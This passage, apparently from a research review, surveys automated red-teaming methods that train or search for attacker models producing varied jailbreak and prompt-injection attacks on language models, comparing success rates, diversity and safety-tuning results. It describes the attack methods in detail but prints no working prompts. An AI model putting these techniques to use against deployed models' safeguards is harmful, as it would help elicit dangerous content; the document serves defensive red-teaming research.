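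That zero may be due more to the baseline's settings than to novelty bonuses in general. Hong and colleagues had some success against a Llama 2 chat model, although they used a different classifier. Zhao and colleagues found that the method's fixed weight needed adjusting for tougher targets.

Success and variety were both high against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where 81% of the retrained attacker's prompts succeeded and the mean distance between prompts was 0.83. Replacing GPT-2 Small with Llama-3.2-1B raised the success rate to 93% and left the distance almost unchanged. The distances include failed prompts, but these were too few to account for much of the variety.

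A team can also reuse the saved prompts against a new target by rescoring them on that target, filtering them and repeating only the retraining. In tests on five new models, this worked considerably better than using prompts from the original attacker.

Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each method and safety-tuned copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse them. Tuning on the full method's prompts cut the success rate of that method's new attacks from 85% to 4%. The success rate of attacks from the five-example model fell from 18% to 2%. The full method's attacks still succeeded 81% to 92% of the time against copies tuned on the other methods' prompts.

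The gap is very large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Most of the other methods' prompts had never worked, so training the target to refuse them did little to fix its real weaknesses. REINFORCE had a high success rate, but its prompts amounted to one example repeated about 1,000 times.

### Comparing attacks in pairs

The trajectory-balance loss depends on an estimate of Z. If the estimate is twice the true value, every prompt appears twice as likely as it should be, even when the attacker's distribution is already perfect. Updates then lower the probability of whatever prompts the attacker has just written, which adds noise to training.

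*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) attributes much of the instability and mode collapse in GFlowNet attackers to this estimate. In a separate experiment on generating molecules, with about 10 billion possible molecules, trajectory balance failed to converge when the adjustable number for Z started at 0, and worked only when it started at 10.

Their method compares two prompts at a time:

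L(x₁, x₂) = (log [π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − log [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. If the attacker writes two prompts equally often and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is (0 − log 3)², or about 1.2. The loss reaches zero when the attacker writes the 0.9 prompt three times as often as the other.

To see that the target hasn't changed, let f(x) = log π(x) − log R(x). The loss for a pair is the squared difference between their values of f, and its average over random pairs is twice the variance of f. The variance is zero only if f is the same for every prompt, which means the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. The loss compares each prompt's error with the errors of other prompts in the batch, much as GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Comparing every pair in a batch takes about a millisecond of a training step that lasts more than four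 seconds.

Each pairwise comparison combines the noise in two rewards, so Kwon and colleagues ignore any pair whose log rewards differ by less than a set amount, 0.5 in their listed settings. Their method would ignore a pair of prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, since the log rewards differ by only 0.41. Training can still get the relative frequency of these two prompts right if it compares both with a prompt whose reward is 0.3. The target stays the same as long as such chains of comparisons connect all the prompts.

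The researchers also replaced the naturalness term. Their classifier could give gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 or 0.3, so an attacker that hadn't yet found higher-scoring prompts could learn to produce gibberish. Multiplying the reward by q(x) prevents this but keeps the attacker close to what the starting model already tends to write. Instead, they average the log probabilities of a prompt's seven least likely tokens under the starting model. Prompts above a cutoff keep their full reward, and the rest get none.

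This does change the target, so two fluent attacks with the same score should now appear equally often, even if the starting model wrote one of them 100 times as often as the other. There are many more long fluent prompts than short ones, which may be why Stable-GFlowNet's attacks were longer than the ordinary GFlowNet's.

### What Stable-GFlowNet found

In the main test, the attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the target was the version of the same model tuned to follow instructions. Each method wrote 1,024 attacks. Kwon and colleagues grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity, with a threshold of 0.7, and averaged the results over three trials:

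| Attacker | Success rate | Groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation (PPO) | 92% | 3 |
| Curiosity-driven | 37% | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 |
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet found more than seven times as many groups of attacks as the ordinary GFlowNet at almost the same success rate. It also had the most groups under two other clustering methods. When a different classifier judged the attacks, Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 94% of the time and had 107 groups, so the result doesn't depend on a single classifier.

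The comparison with Jailbreak-R1, an 8-billion-parameter attacker used without further training, is less clear. In one run with the same number of queries for each, Jailbreak-R1 had 79 successes in 78 groups, while Stable-GFlowNet had 976 successes in 107 groups. Jailbreak-R1's successes were much less repetitive, and its mean distance was higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.48. A team that can run many more queries might find more kinds of attack with Jailbreak-R1.

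Tests with parts of the method removed help explain the gain over the ordinary GFlowNet:

| Reward | Training loss | Groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Trajectory balance | 0 |
| Score alone | Pairs | 0 |
| Score × starting probability | Trajectory balance | 14 |
| Score × starting probability | Pairs | 20 |
| Score with fluency cutoff | Trajectory balance | 67 |
| Score with fluency cutoff | Pairs | 108 |
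| Score with fluency cutoff | Pairs, ignoring small differences | 121 |

The fluency cutoff increased the number of groups almost fivefold under trajectory balance. Switching to pairs then added about 60%, and ignoring small differences added another 12%. The largest improvement therefore came from changing what the attacker was trained to produce, and a smaller one from making training more stable.

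Pairs aren't essential for the stability either. Replacing the learned Z with the mean error of the batch gave 106 groups, and replacing it with the median gave 110. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and say the main advantage of pairs is the ability to ignore small differences in reward.

The ordinary GFlowNet in these tests used Lee and colleagues' code with trajectory balance and a replay buffer. The description doesn't include the retraining step, which made a large difference in the earlier experiments, so Stable-GFlowNet may not have been compared with the strongest version of the ordinary GFlowNet.

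When transferred to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 15% of the time and formed 52 groups, while the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 32% of the time and formed only six. The success rates varied greatly between trials, so the number of groups is the more reliable result. The attacks were less varied in the kinds of harm they covered. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks covered seven of the classifier's categories and the ordinary GFlowNet's covered four, but violent crime was the most common category for both. Yun and colleagues likewise found that GFlowNet attackers settle on a few categories.

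The safety-tuning results are more informative than those of Lee and colleagues, because the two GFlowNet attackers had similar success rates and so supplied similar numbers of working attacks. After tuning on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, the target still failed on 23% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. After tuning on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, it failed on only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks and 0.75% of new attacks from Stable-GFlowNet. The two sets of attacks differed in length and complexity as well as variety, but the results are good evidence that a successful attacker can be a poor source of training data if its attacks are repetitive.

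### Exploring before attacking

Lee and Lee (2026) also separate variety from success, but without a GFlowNet. In *ToxiPrompt*, they first train an attacker only for novelty, then train it to succeed. The attacker is a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and starts from human-written red-teaming attempts that Anthropic published.

The exploration stage rewards prompts for differing in meaning and wording from others in the batch, and adds a small entropy bonus. A separate model paraphrases the most novel prompts, and the best paraphrases go on to the next stage. The exploration stage does not measure toxicity.

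In the attack stage, the attacker writes new prompts from these seeds, and the target answers each one several times. The reward depends on the most toxic answer, so a prompt that works only occasionally can still score well. An S-shaped function makes the reward rise fastest around a threshold and level off above it, and the threshold rises during training. The reward still includes a novelty term. A KL penalty initially keeps the attacker close to its exploration-stage version, then weakens.

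Lee and Lee choose the final version of the attacker by the harmonic mean of diversity D and toxicity T, which is 2DT/(D + T). An attacker with D = 0.9 and T = 0.1 scores only 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. This prevents a very high value on one measure from making up for a very low value on the other. In the final comparison, D is 1 − Self-BLEU and T is the average toxicity score:

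| Attacker | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| GFlowNet with retraining | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CALM | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

CALM is another attacker trained with a curiosity reward. ToxiPrompt improves on it mostly in the variety of its wording, which ToxiPrompt's novelty reward and selection rule also measure. Some of ToxiPrompt's published prompts mix English with other languages, which alone reduces word overlap. The starting attempts probably added variety too, but they can't explain the whole result, because a version without any training did poorly on both measures.

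The evidence that ToxiPrompt draws more harmful replies is somewhat independent of the training reward. Three people rated 20 replies per method, drawn from each method's 30 most harmful, and the average rating was 0.85 for ToxiPrompt, 0.52 for CALM and 0.47 for the GFlowNet. The raters agreed moderately, and their ratings measure how harmful the worst replies were, not how often they occurred. ToxiPrompt may also benefit from extra tries, because at test time it generates several candidates and, among those that are novel enough, keeps the one that draws the most toxic reply. Limiting every method to the same number of queries to the target would show how much of ToxiPrompt's lead comes from its two-stage training.

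## Assigning goals and keeping archives of attacks

Stable-GFlowNet generated varied attacks, but violent crime was the most common category. A team that already knows which harms and tricks it wants to test can request each one directly instead of relying on a general measure of novelty. It can assign the attacker a goal for each attempt, keep an archive with a slot for each kind of attack, or do both.

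### Rainbow Teaming's grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into a grid. The rows are ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and the columns are ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells stores the best attack found so far for that combination of risk and style. The method adapts MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), a quality-diversity search algorithm. Such algorithms look for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution.

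Rainbow Teaming doesn't train an attacker. It uses existing language models and repeats this cycle:

1. Pick a stored attack at random, and pick a cell for the new attack, favouring cells whose current attacks work poorly.
2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the attack to fit the cell's risk category and then its style.
3. Discard the new version if its wording is too close to the original, as measured by BLEU.
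4. Send the new attack to the target, and have a judge model compare the answer with the answer to the attack already in the cell.
5. Keep whichever attack drew the more unsafe answer.

The judge compares two answers because scores on a fixed scale stop being useful once attacks reach the top of it. If two attacks both score 1.0, the scores don't show which is better, and the archive stops improving.

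The grid resists collapse because a new attack can replace only the one stored in its own cell. Suppose the attack stored for fraud and role play works 90% of the time and the other 99 attacks each work 40% of the time. An attacker trained only for reward would move all its probability to the 90% attack. The archive keeps each of the other 99 until the search finds a better attack for the same cell.

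Each cell also has a fixed weight of 1/100 in the archive's average success rate. In this example, the best attack succeeds 90% of the time and the other 99 succeed 40% of the time, so the average is 40.5%. Improving the best attack to 99% would raise the average by only 0.09 percentage points, while improving the other 99 to 50% would raise it by 9.9 points. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from improving the weaker attacks.

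A strong attack can still spread, since the mutator may carry its trick into other cells. Samvelyan and colleagues want this, because an attack that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another. Success rates were lower both when they stopped reusing stored attacks and when they allowed rewriting only within the same cell.

Near-copies of one attack can fill much of the grid. Removing the BLEU filter raised the share of stored attacks that worked from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts in many cells. Some copying is possible even with the filter, because it compares a new attack only with the one it came from. Two rewrites of the same attack can therefore both pass even if they are nearly identical.

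### What Rainbow Teaming found

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with GPT-4 as the classifier. The success rate among all the attacks generated was probably much lower, because with 2,000 rounds and 100 cells, each stored attack is the best of about 20 on average.

Specific requests were harder than broad categories. Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to write 1,000 attacks for the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and compared them with 2,000 from PAIR, an earlier method that refines prompts for one behaviour at a time. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, found at least one success for 41 behaviours with Rainbow Teaming and 11 with PAIR. The benchmark's own classifier found successes for only seven with Rainbow Teaming and one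 with PAIR. Rainbow Teaming did better under both classifiers, but its result depended heavily on which one was used.

The researchers also trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the attacks in 12 archives. The success rate of attacks from three other archives then fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the tuned model, 39% of the attacks in the new archive worked. The 39% figure is a better guide to the remaining risk, because the three test archives contained only attacks found against the old model. A team that tests a repaired model only on stored attacks could badly overestimate the improvement.

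### A scoring rule for each goal

In Rainbow Teaming, people must choose the categories in advance. Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a language model to write specific goals and a rule for judging whether each was met. For example, if the goal is to make the target urge the user to exercise every day, the rule is a yes-or-no question about whether the answer does so. The reward is the probability that a judge model assigns to "yes".

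Varied goals are easy to get because they don't have to work as attacks. In one prompt, the team gave a model two examples and asked for 200 more. They also had a model turn existing human red-teaming data into goals and rules.

Using a separate rule for each goal makes it harder for the generator to earn reward by eliciting the wrong failure, such as the profanity that a general safety classifier can encourage.

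The attacker was a model without safety training, because a safety-trained model might have refused the task. This precaution may not always be necessary, since Padmakumar and colleagues later turned a safety-trained model into an effective attacker.

### Rewarding different attempts at the same goal

Different goals don't guarantee different methods, since an attacker can put every harmful request inside the same satirical article. Beutel and colleagues therefore have the attacker make several attempts at each goal. They give it its earlier attempts and whether each one worked, and reward it more if the next attempt differs.

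To compare styles, the team removes the directions that reveal the goal from each embedding, as CoFiBreak does. It finds these directions from example attacks, one for each goal in the batch. The examples have styles of their own, so this step probably removes some information about style too. The diversity reward is then

1 − the highest similarity in style to any earlier attempt

The first attempt has no earlier attempts to differ from, so the attacker is rewarded for keeping it close to the example attack for its goal. The examples are varied, which helps keep attacks on different goals distinct. The team also penalised long attacks, after finding that the attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

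The total reward is the product of these terms. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 for both gets 0.36. If the terms were added, the totals would be 1.0 and 1.2, so neglecting diversity would lower the reward much less.

The diversity reward compares attempts only within one sequence, so an attacker could learn five styles and reuse them for every goal without losing any of the reward.

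### Results in two applications

Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. They trained each kind of attacker three times. The multi-step versions made five attempts per goal in training, and all the attackers made ten per goal in testing.

In one application, prompt injection, the team trained the attackers to plant instructions in web pages and tested them on the results of function calls, with 1,102 new goals. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time. Training with the rules and examples raised this to 32%, and rewarding different attempts raised it to 42%, or 35% when only style was compared. Mean distance stayed between 0.20 and 0.23, so the varied goals seem to have prevented the collapse that reward training often causes.

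The other application was eliciting unsafe answers, with 654 test goals. The success rates here come from OpenAI's general moderation classifier:

| Attacker | Success rate | Mean distance | Mean distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Rules and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
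| Several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, compared by style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Each addition to the method made the styles more varied and the attacks somewhat less successful. The curiosity-driven result is unreliable because its success rate had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across the three runs. The attacker rewarded for differences in style was also bound to have an advantage on the style measure.

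A more serious problem is that the attacks in this application mostly did not match their assigned goals. The attacker trained with rules and examples satisfied the rule for its assigned goal 15% of the time, and the two that made several attempts did so only 3% of the time. The reward for success was the average of the rule's score and the moderation classifier's score, so an attack that satisfied only the classifier still received half the reward. Multiplying the two scores would have given such an attack no reward, but it might also have left the attacker with too little reward to learn from.

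The rules therefore contributed little to the variety in the table. In a further test with one run per setting, training with the rules but without the example attacks gave results close to training for success alone. Adding the examples made the attacks more varied. In the prompt-injection task, by contrast, the rule was the only measure of success, so the attacker had to pursue its goal to get any reward.

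### Training attackers for particular cells

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine a grid with trained attackers. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. In each training step, the attacker receives a category c and a style s and writes an attack x to fit them. Its reward is the average, over the target's answers, of

P(c) × P(s) × toxicity

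P(c) and P(s) are the probabilities that judge models give to the assigned category and style. Suppose an attack has a toxicity score of 0.9 and a 90% probability of belonging to the assigned category. If the probability that it has the assigned style is 80%, the reward is 0.65. If that probability is only 5%, the reward falls to 0.04. An attacker that repeats the same attack for every cell therefore gets a low reward in most of them.

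The method, QDRT, uses a GFlowNet to train four attackers based on GPT-2 and divides the styles among them. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles. The attackers take turns, and each receives the remaining style it produces most often. It also divides the replay buffer by cell, so successful attacks of a common kind can't push out those of a rare kind.

Wang and colleagues measured coverage, the share of cells for which a method produced at least one attack:

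| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Reward maximisation (REINFORCE) | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Imitation, with the cell specified | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation row shows an attacker trained without rewards to copy existing attacks for a specified cell. It covered about as much of the grid as the GFlowNet or more, so much of the benefit may come from telling the attacker what to write. Rainbow Teaming's coverage is low partly because it started from the raw data, while the trained attackers had learned from an improved version.

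Coverage doesn't measure success, because even a harmless attack fills an empty cell. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the QD-score, which adds up the toxicity of the best attack in each cell. Dividing this score by the number of filled cells gives an average toxicity of 0.69 for QDRT on Llama, 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen. The GFlowNet's averages are similar, at 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82, so QDRT's advantage is that it filled more cells.

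The researchers also relabelled the attack styles using a model that was not used in training. QDRT's scores fell by 2% to 10% and the GFlowNet's by 4% to 11%, so QDRT stayed well ahead. This is good evidence that QDRT had not just learned the quirks of one style judge. The evidence that individual labels were right is weaker, because when an attack moves to another cell, the next best attack takes its place and the total may hardly change.

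### Choosing combinations from a large library

A grid of 154 cells is small enough to fill, but public collections now contain thousands of harmful requests and tactics. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) uses a library of 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. One request and one tactic can be combined in about 670 million ways, and adding a second tactic raises the number to over eight trillion. An older method, WildTeaming, combines requests and tactics at random and has an attacker model turn each combination into a prompt.

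Zymet and colleagues replace the random choice with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and has to balance repeating what has worked against trying something new. Before each attack, the program draws 500 random combinations. A small neural network predicts how well each will work and how uncertain that prediction is. For each combination, the program then draws a random score from a normal distribution, with the prediction as its mean and the uncertainty as its spread, and uses the combination with the highest score. It updates the network with the judge's verdict on the resulting attack.

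For example, suppose one combination has a predicted success of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a predicted success of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second has about a 26% chance of getting the higher score, so the program often tries it. If both standard deviations were a third as large, the chance would fall to about 2%. A setting that controls the standard deviations therefore controls how much the bandit explores.

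The network has only 2,201 adjustable weights when it handles one request and one tactic. It can learn from a few thousand attacks because its inputs are compressed embeddings, so a success with one request about fraud raises the predictions for similar requests. After a combination works, the program never uses it again, so the bandit must find others, though it can still pair the same request with a different tactic.

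These are the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with each attack based on one request and one tactic:

| Measure | Random choice | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
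| Mean similarity | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The cautious bandit, which explores more, found more successes than random choice at almost the same similarity. The aggressive bandit had over five times as many successes as random choice but only 22% more requests, so it used each successful request about four times on average. The aggressive setting could suit a team collecting many examples of known weaknesses, but a team surveying a model for the first time would learn more from the cautious one.

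The tactic counts overstate the variety because many entries in the library describe similar tricks. When Zymet and colleagues clustered the cautious bandit's successful choices, the 1,414 tactics fell into nine families and the 1,321 requests into 14 groups. The counts also include every tactic the attacker was told to use, and it may not have used all of them in the prompts it wrote.

The bandit's training against Mistral-7B also helped it attack Llama-3-70B. Without further learning, the aggressive version succeeded on 25% of its attempts against Llama-3-70B, compared with 9% for random choice.

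In a separate test against Llama-3-70B, the method succeeded on 93% of the HarmBench requests. The published result for AutoDAN-Turbo, which develops its own tactics, was 67%. Zymet and colleagues allowed up to 150 attempts per request, so the 93% doesn't imply that individual attacks were reliable.

The bandit can only choose tactics from the library. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as AutoDAN-Turbo have an advantage because they may find tactics that nobody has documented.

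### Evolving strategies instead of wording

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) applies MAP-Elites to descriptions of attacks. Each description names a strategy, an optional second strategy, a persona and a text encoding, and a template turns it into a prompt. A mutation might change the encoding but keep the strategy. The descriptions let people see what each stored attack is meant to do, which isn't always clear from the text of an evolved prompt.

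The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges. The search filled 36 of them across four target models. Coverage stopped rising after about 20 of the 30 generations, which Mitra takes as a sign that the search was long enough. It may also mean that many cells were unreachable. Every prompt contained the same short placeholder request, so the strategy and encoding probably determined most of its length.

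GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable to hypothetical and staged multi-turn framings combined with an encoding, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was also vulnerable to encoded direct requests. A single success rate would not show this difference. But the placeholder request was only for "something harmful" in general, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have given dangerous details.

The judge was also crude. It looked for refusal phrases and gave ambiguous answers a score of 0.4, and Mitra estimates from 50 answers that it was wrong about 12% of the time. Every strategy tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet peaked at 0.4. Mitra suggests that the model's soft refusals gave the search nothing to improve on. An archive replaces an attack only when a new one scores higher, so if every attack scores 0.4, it keeps the first to reach each cell. Claude may have been robust, or a better judge might have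 found differences between its answers.

### What a full grid can hide

A grid archive preserves diversity only along its axes. If the axes are risk category and attack style, the archive may keep only one of two attacks that differ just in language or in whether they need a long conversation, unless the list of styles includes these differences. Adding an axis for language would help, but ten languages would increase the number of cells from 100 to 1,000. Over 2,000 rounds, the average number of tries per cell would fall from 20 to two.

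The list of categories may also be incomplete in ways the team can't foresee. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a newer attacker from OpenAI, reports a much higher success rate than human red teamers achieved, but acknowledges that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the model misses. A fixed grid has the same weakness, which is easy to forget when the coverage figure is high.

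*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by their text during the search instead of using fixed categories. This could accommodate an unforeseen kind of attack. But if the grouping depends mostly on wording, it may separate paraphrases of one trick and combine different tricks that share a vocabulary.

Labelling errors can also fill cells that should be empty, and one error is enough to fill a cell. Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 attacks in one style and the style judge is right 98% of the time. If the 200 errors are spread evenly over ten other styles, each appears to have 20 attacks. The team would report that it had covered all 11 styles when the attacker had used only one. Real errors are less evenly spread, but they can still make coverage look wider than it is.

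Rainbow Teaming avoids such classifier errors by choosing the cell before writing the attack, but it doesn't check that the attack fits the cell. The judge compares only the answers, so an attack meant as role play stays in the role-play column even if the mutator wrote something else. The risk categories seem mostly correct, because Llama Guard marked 95% of the attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B as successful, and it counted a success only if the answer violated the assigned category. The experiments include no similar check of the styles.

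Success labels can also be wrong. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, the automatic judge marked every attack in the archives as successful. Human experts agreed with the judge on 92% to 94% of the attacks against two of the targets and 80% of those against the other two.

Attacks can also repeat within a cell. QDRT's buffer keeps the most toxic attacks in each cell without checking how similar they are, so 30 versions of one role-play attack can displace a different attack that scores slightly lower. Rainbow Teaming stores only one attack per cell, which hides the repetition but still discards attacks that expose a second weakness. A novelty bonus that compares attacks within a cell could help both methods.

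The worst remaining failure can be severe even when coverage is high. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove this for archives of attacks on models that score the steps of a solution. Suppose a team repairs 95 of 100 cells so that no failure in them has a severity above 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the worst failures in each cell is then at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.07, but one of the five remaining cells could still contain a failure of severity 1.

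Their simulation had 576 cells of known severity. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% didn't make the worst remaining failure less severe, and at 96% coverage it was still 62% as severe as the worst failure before any repairs. To put a limit on the worst case, we would need to know how far any possible attack can be from a tested one and how quickly severity can change over that distance, and nobody has those figures for attacks written in ordinary language.

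Shihab and Afrin also used an archive to repair a real scoring model. The repaired model had fewer and milder failures, but they attribute the improvement to training on attacks in general, not to the archive's diversity. This is a reason for caution about Rainbow Teaming's safety-tuning results, which lacked a comparison with an equal number of less varied attacks.

Teams can reduce some of these problems with little effort. They can count a cell as covered only after several different attacks in it have succeeded, and have people check the labels of a random sample. Adding a "none of these" label and reading the items that receive it can reveal a missing category. Teams can also base categories on behaviours found by diversity sampling, so that the grid reflects both what the target does and what the testers expected.

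## Changing the target or the reward as attacks are found

A novelty bonus or a grid encourages an attacker to try new attacks while its best attack still works. Once the attacker has found its best attack, developers can instead make that attack stop working or stop rewarding it. An attacker that maximises reward then has to find other attacks, even if nobody has chosen a diversity measure or written a list of categories.

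### How a patch moves the attacker on

Suppose an attacker can write three kinds of attack. A succeeds 90% of the time, B 70% and C 50%. Trained only for success, the attacker collapses onto A. The developers then train the target to refuse A, which cuts its success rate to 10% and makes B the best attack. Once they have patched B too, the best attack is C:

| Stage | A | B | C | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
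| Before any patch | 90% | 70% | 50% | A |
| After patching A | 10% | 70% | 50% | B |
| After patching B | 10% | 10% | 50% | C |
| After patching B, if the target partly forgets A | 60% | 10% | 50% | A |

If the patches keep working, the developers see all three attacks, even though the attacker looks only for the best one in each round. They have to save each round's attacks, because the final attacker writes only C.

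The last row shows what can happen if the developers tune the target only on B in the second round. The target may lose some of its resistance to A. The attacker then returns to A, and C stays hidden even though it works half the time. Patching A again may undo the patch for B, so the attacker could alternate between the two indefinitely. Training the target on every attack found so far makes this less likely.

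The attacker must also still be able to write B. If it almost never does, training may never reinforce B, while A still succeeds occasionally.

The breadth of the patch matters too. If the target learns to refuse only certain wordings of A, the attacker can recover its reward by rewording the attack. If the target learns to refuse nearly everything, B and C stop working before anyone finds them, and the target becomes useless for harmless requests.

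### Tuning the target and restarting the attacker

Active Attacks, the method of Yun and colleagues, adds periodic patches to a GFlowNet attacker. It repeats these steps:

1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps, and save every prompt whose answer the judge scores as harmful enough.
2. Have the target write a refusal to each prompt saved so far, and train the target on these refusals.
3. Put the attacker back to its starting version and empty its replay buffer, but keep the saved prompts.

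After 5,000 steps in total, the researchers train a final attacker to imitate the saved prompts from all the rounds, much as Lee and colleagues did. The restart deals with an attacker that can no longer write anything but A. Using all the saved prompts in the second step should keep the target from forgetting earlier patches.

Yun and colleagues trained the attacker, Qwen2.5-1.5B, separately against four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The judge was Llama Guard 2, which sorts harmful content into 11 categories. They report that Active Attacks found prompts in six of the categories, while the older methods each converged on one. REINFORCE and the novelty bonus converged on non-violent crimes (mostly computer intrusion), and the ordinary GFlowNet converged on finding people's addresses.

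This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The accompanying table gives six example prompts per method, and the six from Active Attacks fall into six different categories, so the count may describe the examples better than the full output. One of the six, which the judge classified as specialised advice, just asks how doctors treat tetanus.

The researchers also measured variety across larger sets of prompts using what they call categorical distance, which is essentially the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories, counting "not harmful" as a twelfth. It is 0.83 for an even split among six categories and zero for a single category. Active Attacks did clearly better on this measure than the other methods, including some whose prompts had fairly high cosine distances. Variety rose for about five rounds, then levelled off.

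### What the patched rounds added

To test the attacks as training data, Yun and colleagues tuned copies of each target on 1,024 prompts from each method, then attacked the copies with new prompts. These are the success rates, averaged over the four targets and three runs:

| Target tuned on prompts from | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 97% | 89% |
| REINFORCE | 37% | 55% |
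| Novelty bonus | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Prompts from Active Attacks worked slightly less often on the untuned targets, but training the targets on them gave much better protection. The prompts' greater variety probably explains this result, since a larger supply of working attacks can't.

The reported gain of more than 400 times for Active Attacks over GFlowNet exaggerates the gap. It is the ratio of two success rates on one target. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time after the target was tuned on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time after it was tuned on prompts from Active Attacks. If each run used 1,024 test prompts, 0.07% is about two successes across three runs, so one more or less would change the ratio greatly. The 31.28% rate is more informative, although it also varied a lot between runs.

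The prompts found against the smallest target were also useful for tuning other models. Nine models with 3 to 70 billion parameters resisted at least 97% of attacks from the various methods after being tuned on them. After tuning on GFlowNet prompts, the figure ranged from 56% to nearly 100%.

Some of this protection may come from refusing too much. The patches consist of refusals, so a saved question about tetanus would teach the target to refuse an ordinary medical question. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, not refusals of harmless requests. Tava's co-training included harmless requests in the tuning data to avoid this problem.

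Patching the smallest target added only 78 minutes, or 6%, to a GFlowNet run of about 22.5 hours, and both methods made the same number of queries to the judge. Patching a large target would take longer, since the developers have to tune it several times.

The experiments also don't show how much restarting the attacker contributes, because Yun and colleagues did not test restarting without patching the target, or patching without restarting. Active Attacks trains five attackers in succession, and separately trained attackers may find different attacks even against an unchanged target. Adding the full procedure to REINFORCE and to the novelty-bonus method produced stronger attackers in both cases, so the benefit doesn't depend on GFlowNets.

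### Blocking the reward instead

A team that can't tune the target can change the reward instead. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Defender, a technique that blocks the reward for prompts the attacker has already found. Defender doesn't change the target, so the attacks still work, but the attacker gets the same reward for a blocked attack as for a failed one.

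In the example with three attacks, blocking A lowers its reward from 0.9 to zero, so B becomes the best choice. Blocking is stricter than a novelty bonus, which the reward for a successful attack can outweigh. It also avoids the forgetting problem, because earlier prompts stay on the blocked list when the team adds new ones.

How well blocking works depends on what counts as the same prompt. If the block covers only exact copies, the attacker can change one word and collect the reward again, possibly thousands of times. If it covers everything within a certain embedding distance, it has the weaknesses of that distance measure. For example, one attack may block another that has the same goal but uses a different trick. Patching the target at least tests whether a new attack works for the same reason as the old one, although the patch may also stop attacks that work for a different reason.

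Teamplay, from the same paper, trains two attackers together and adds the KL divergence between them to the reward. Suppose one attacker writes A 90% of the time and B 10%. If the second does the same, the divergence is zero. Reversing the proportions lowers the second attacker's average success rate from 88% to 72% but raises the divergence to 1.76, so it gets a higher reward by reversing them if the divergence has a weight above about 0.09.

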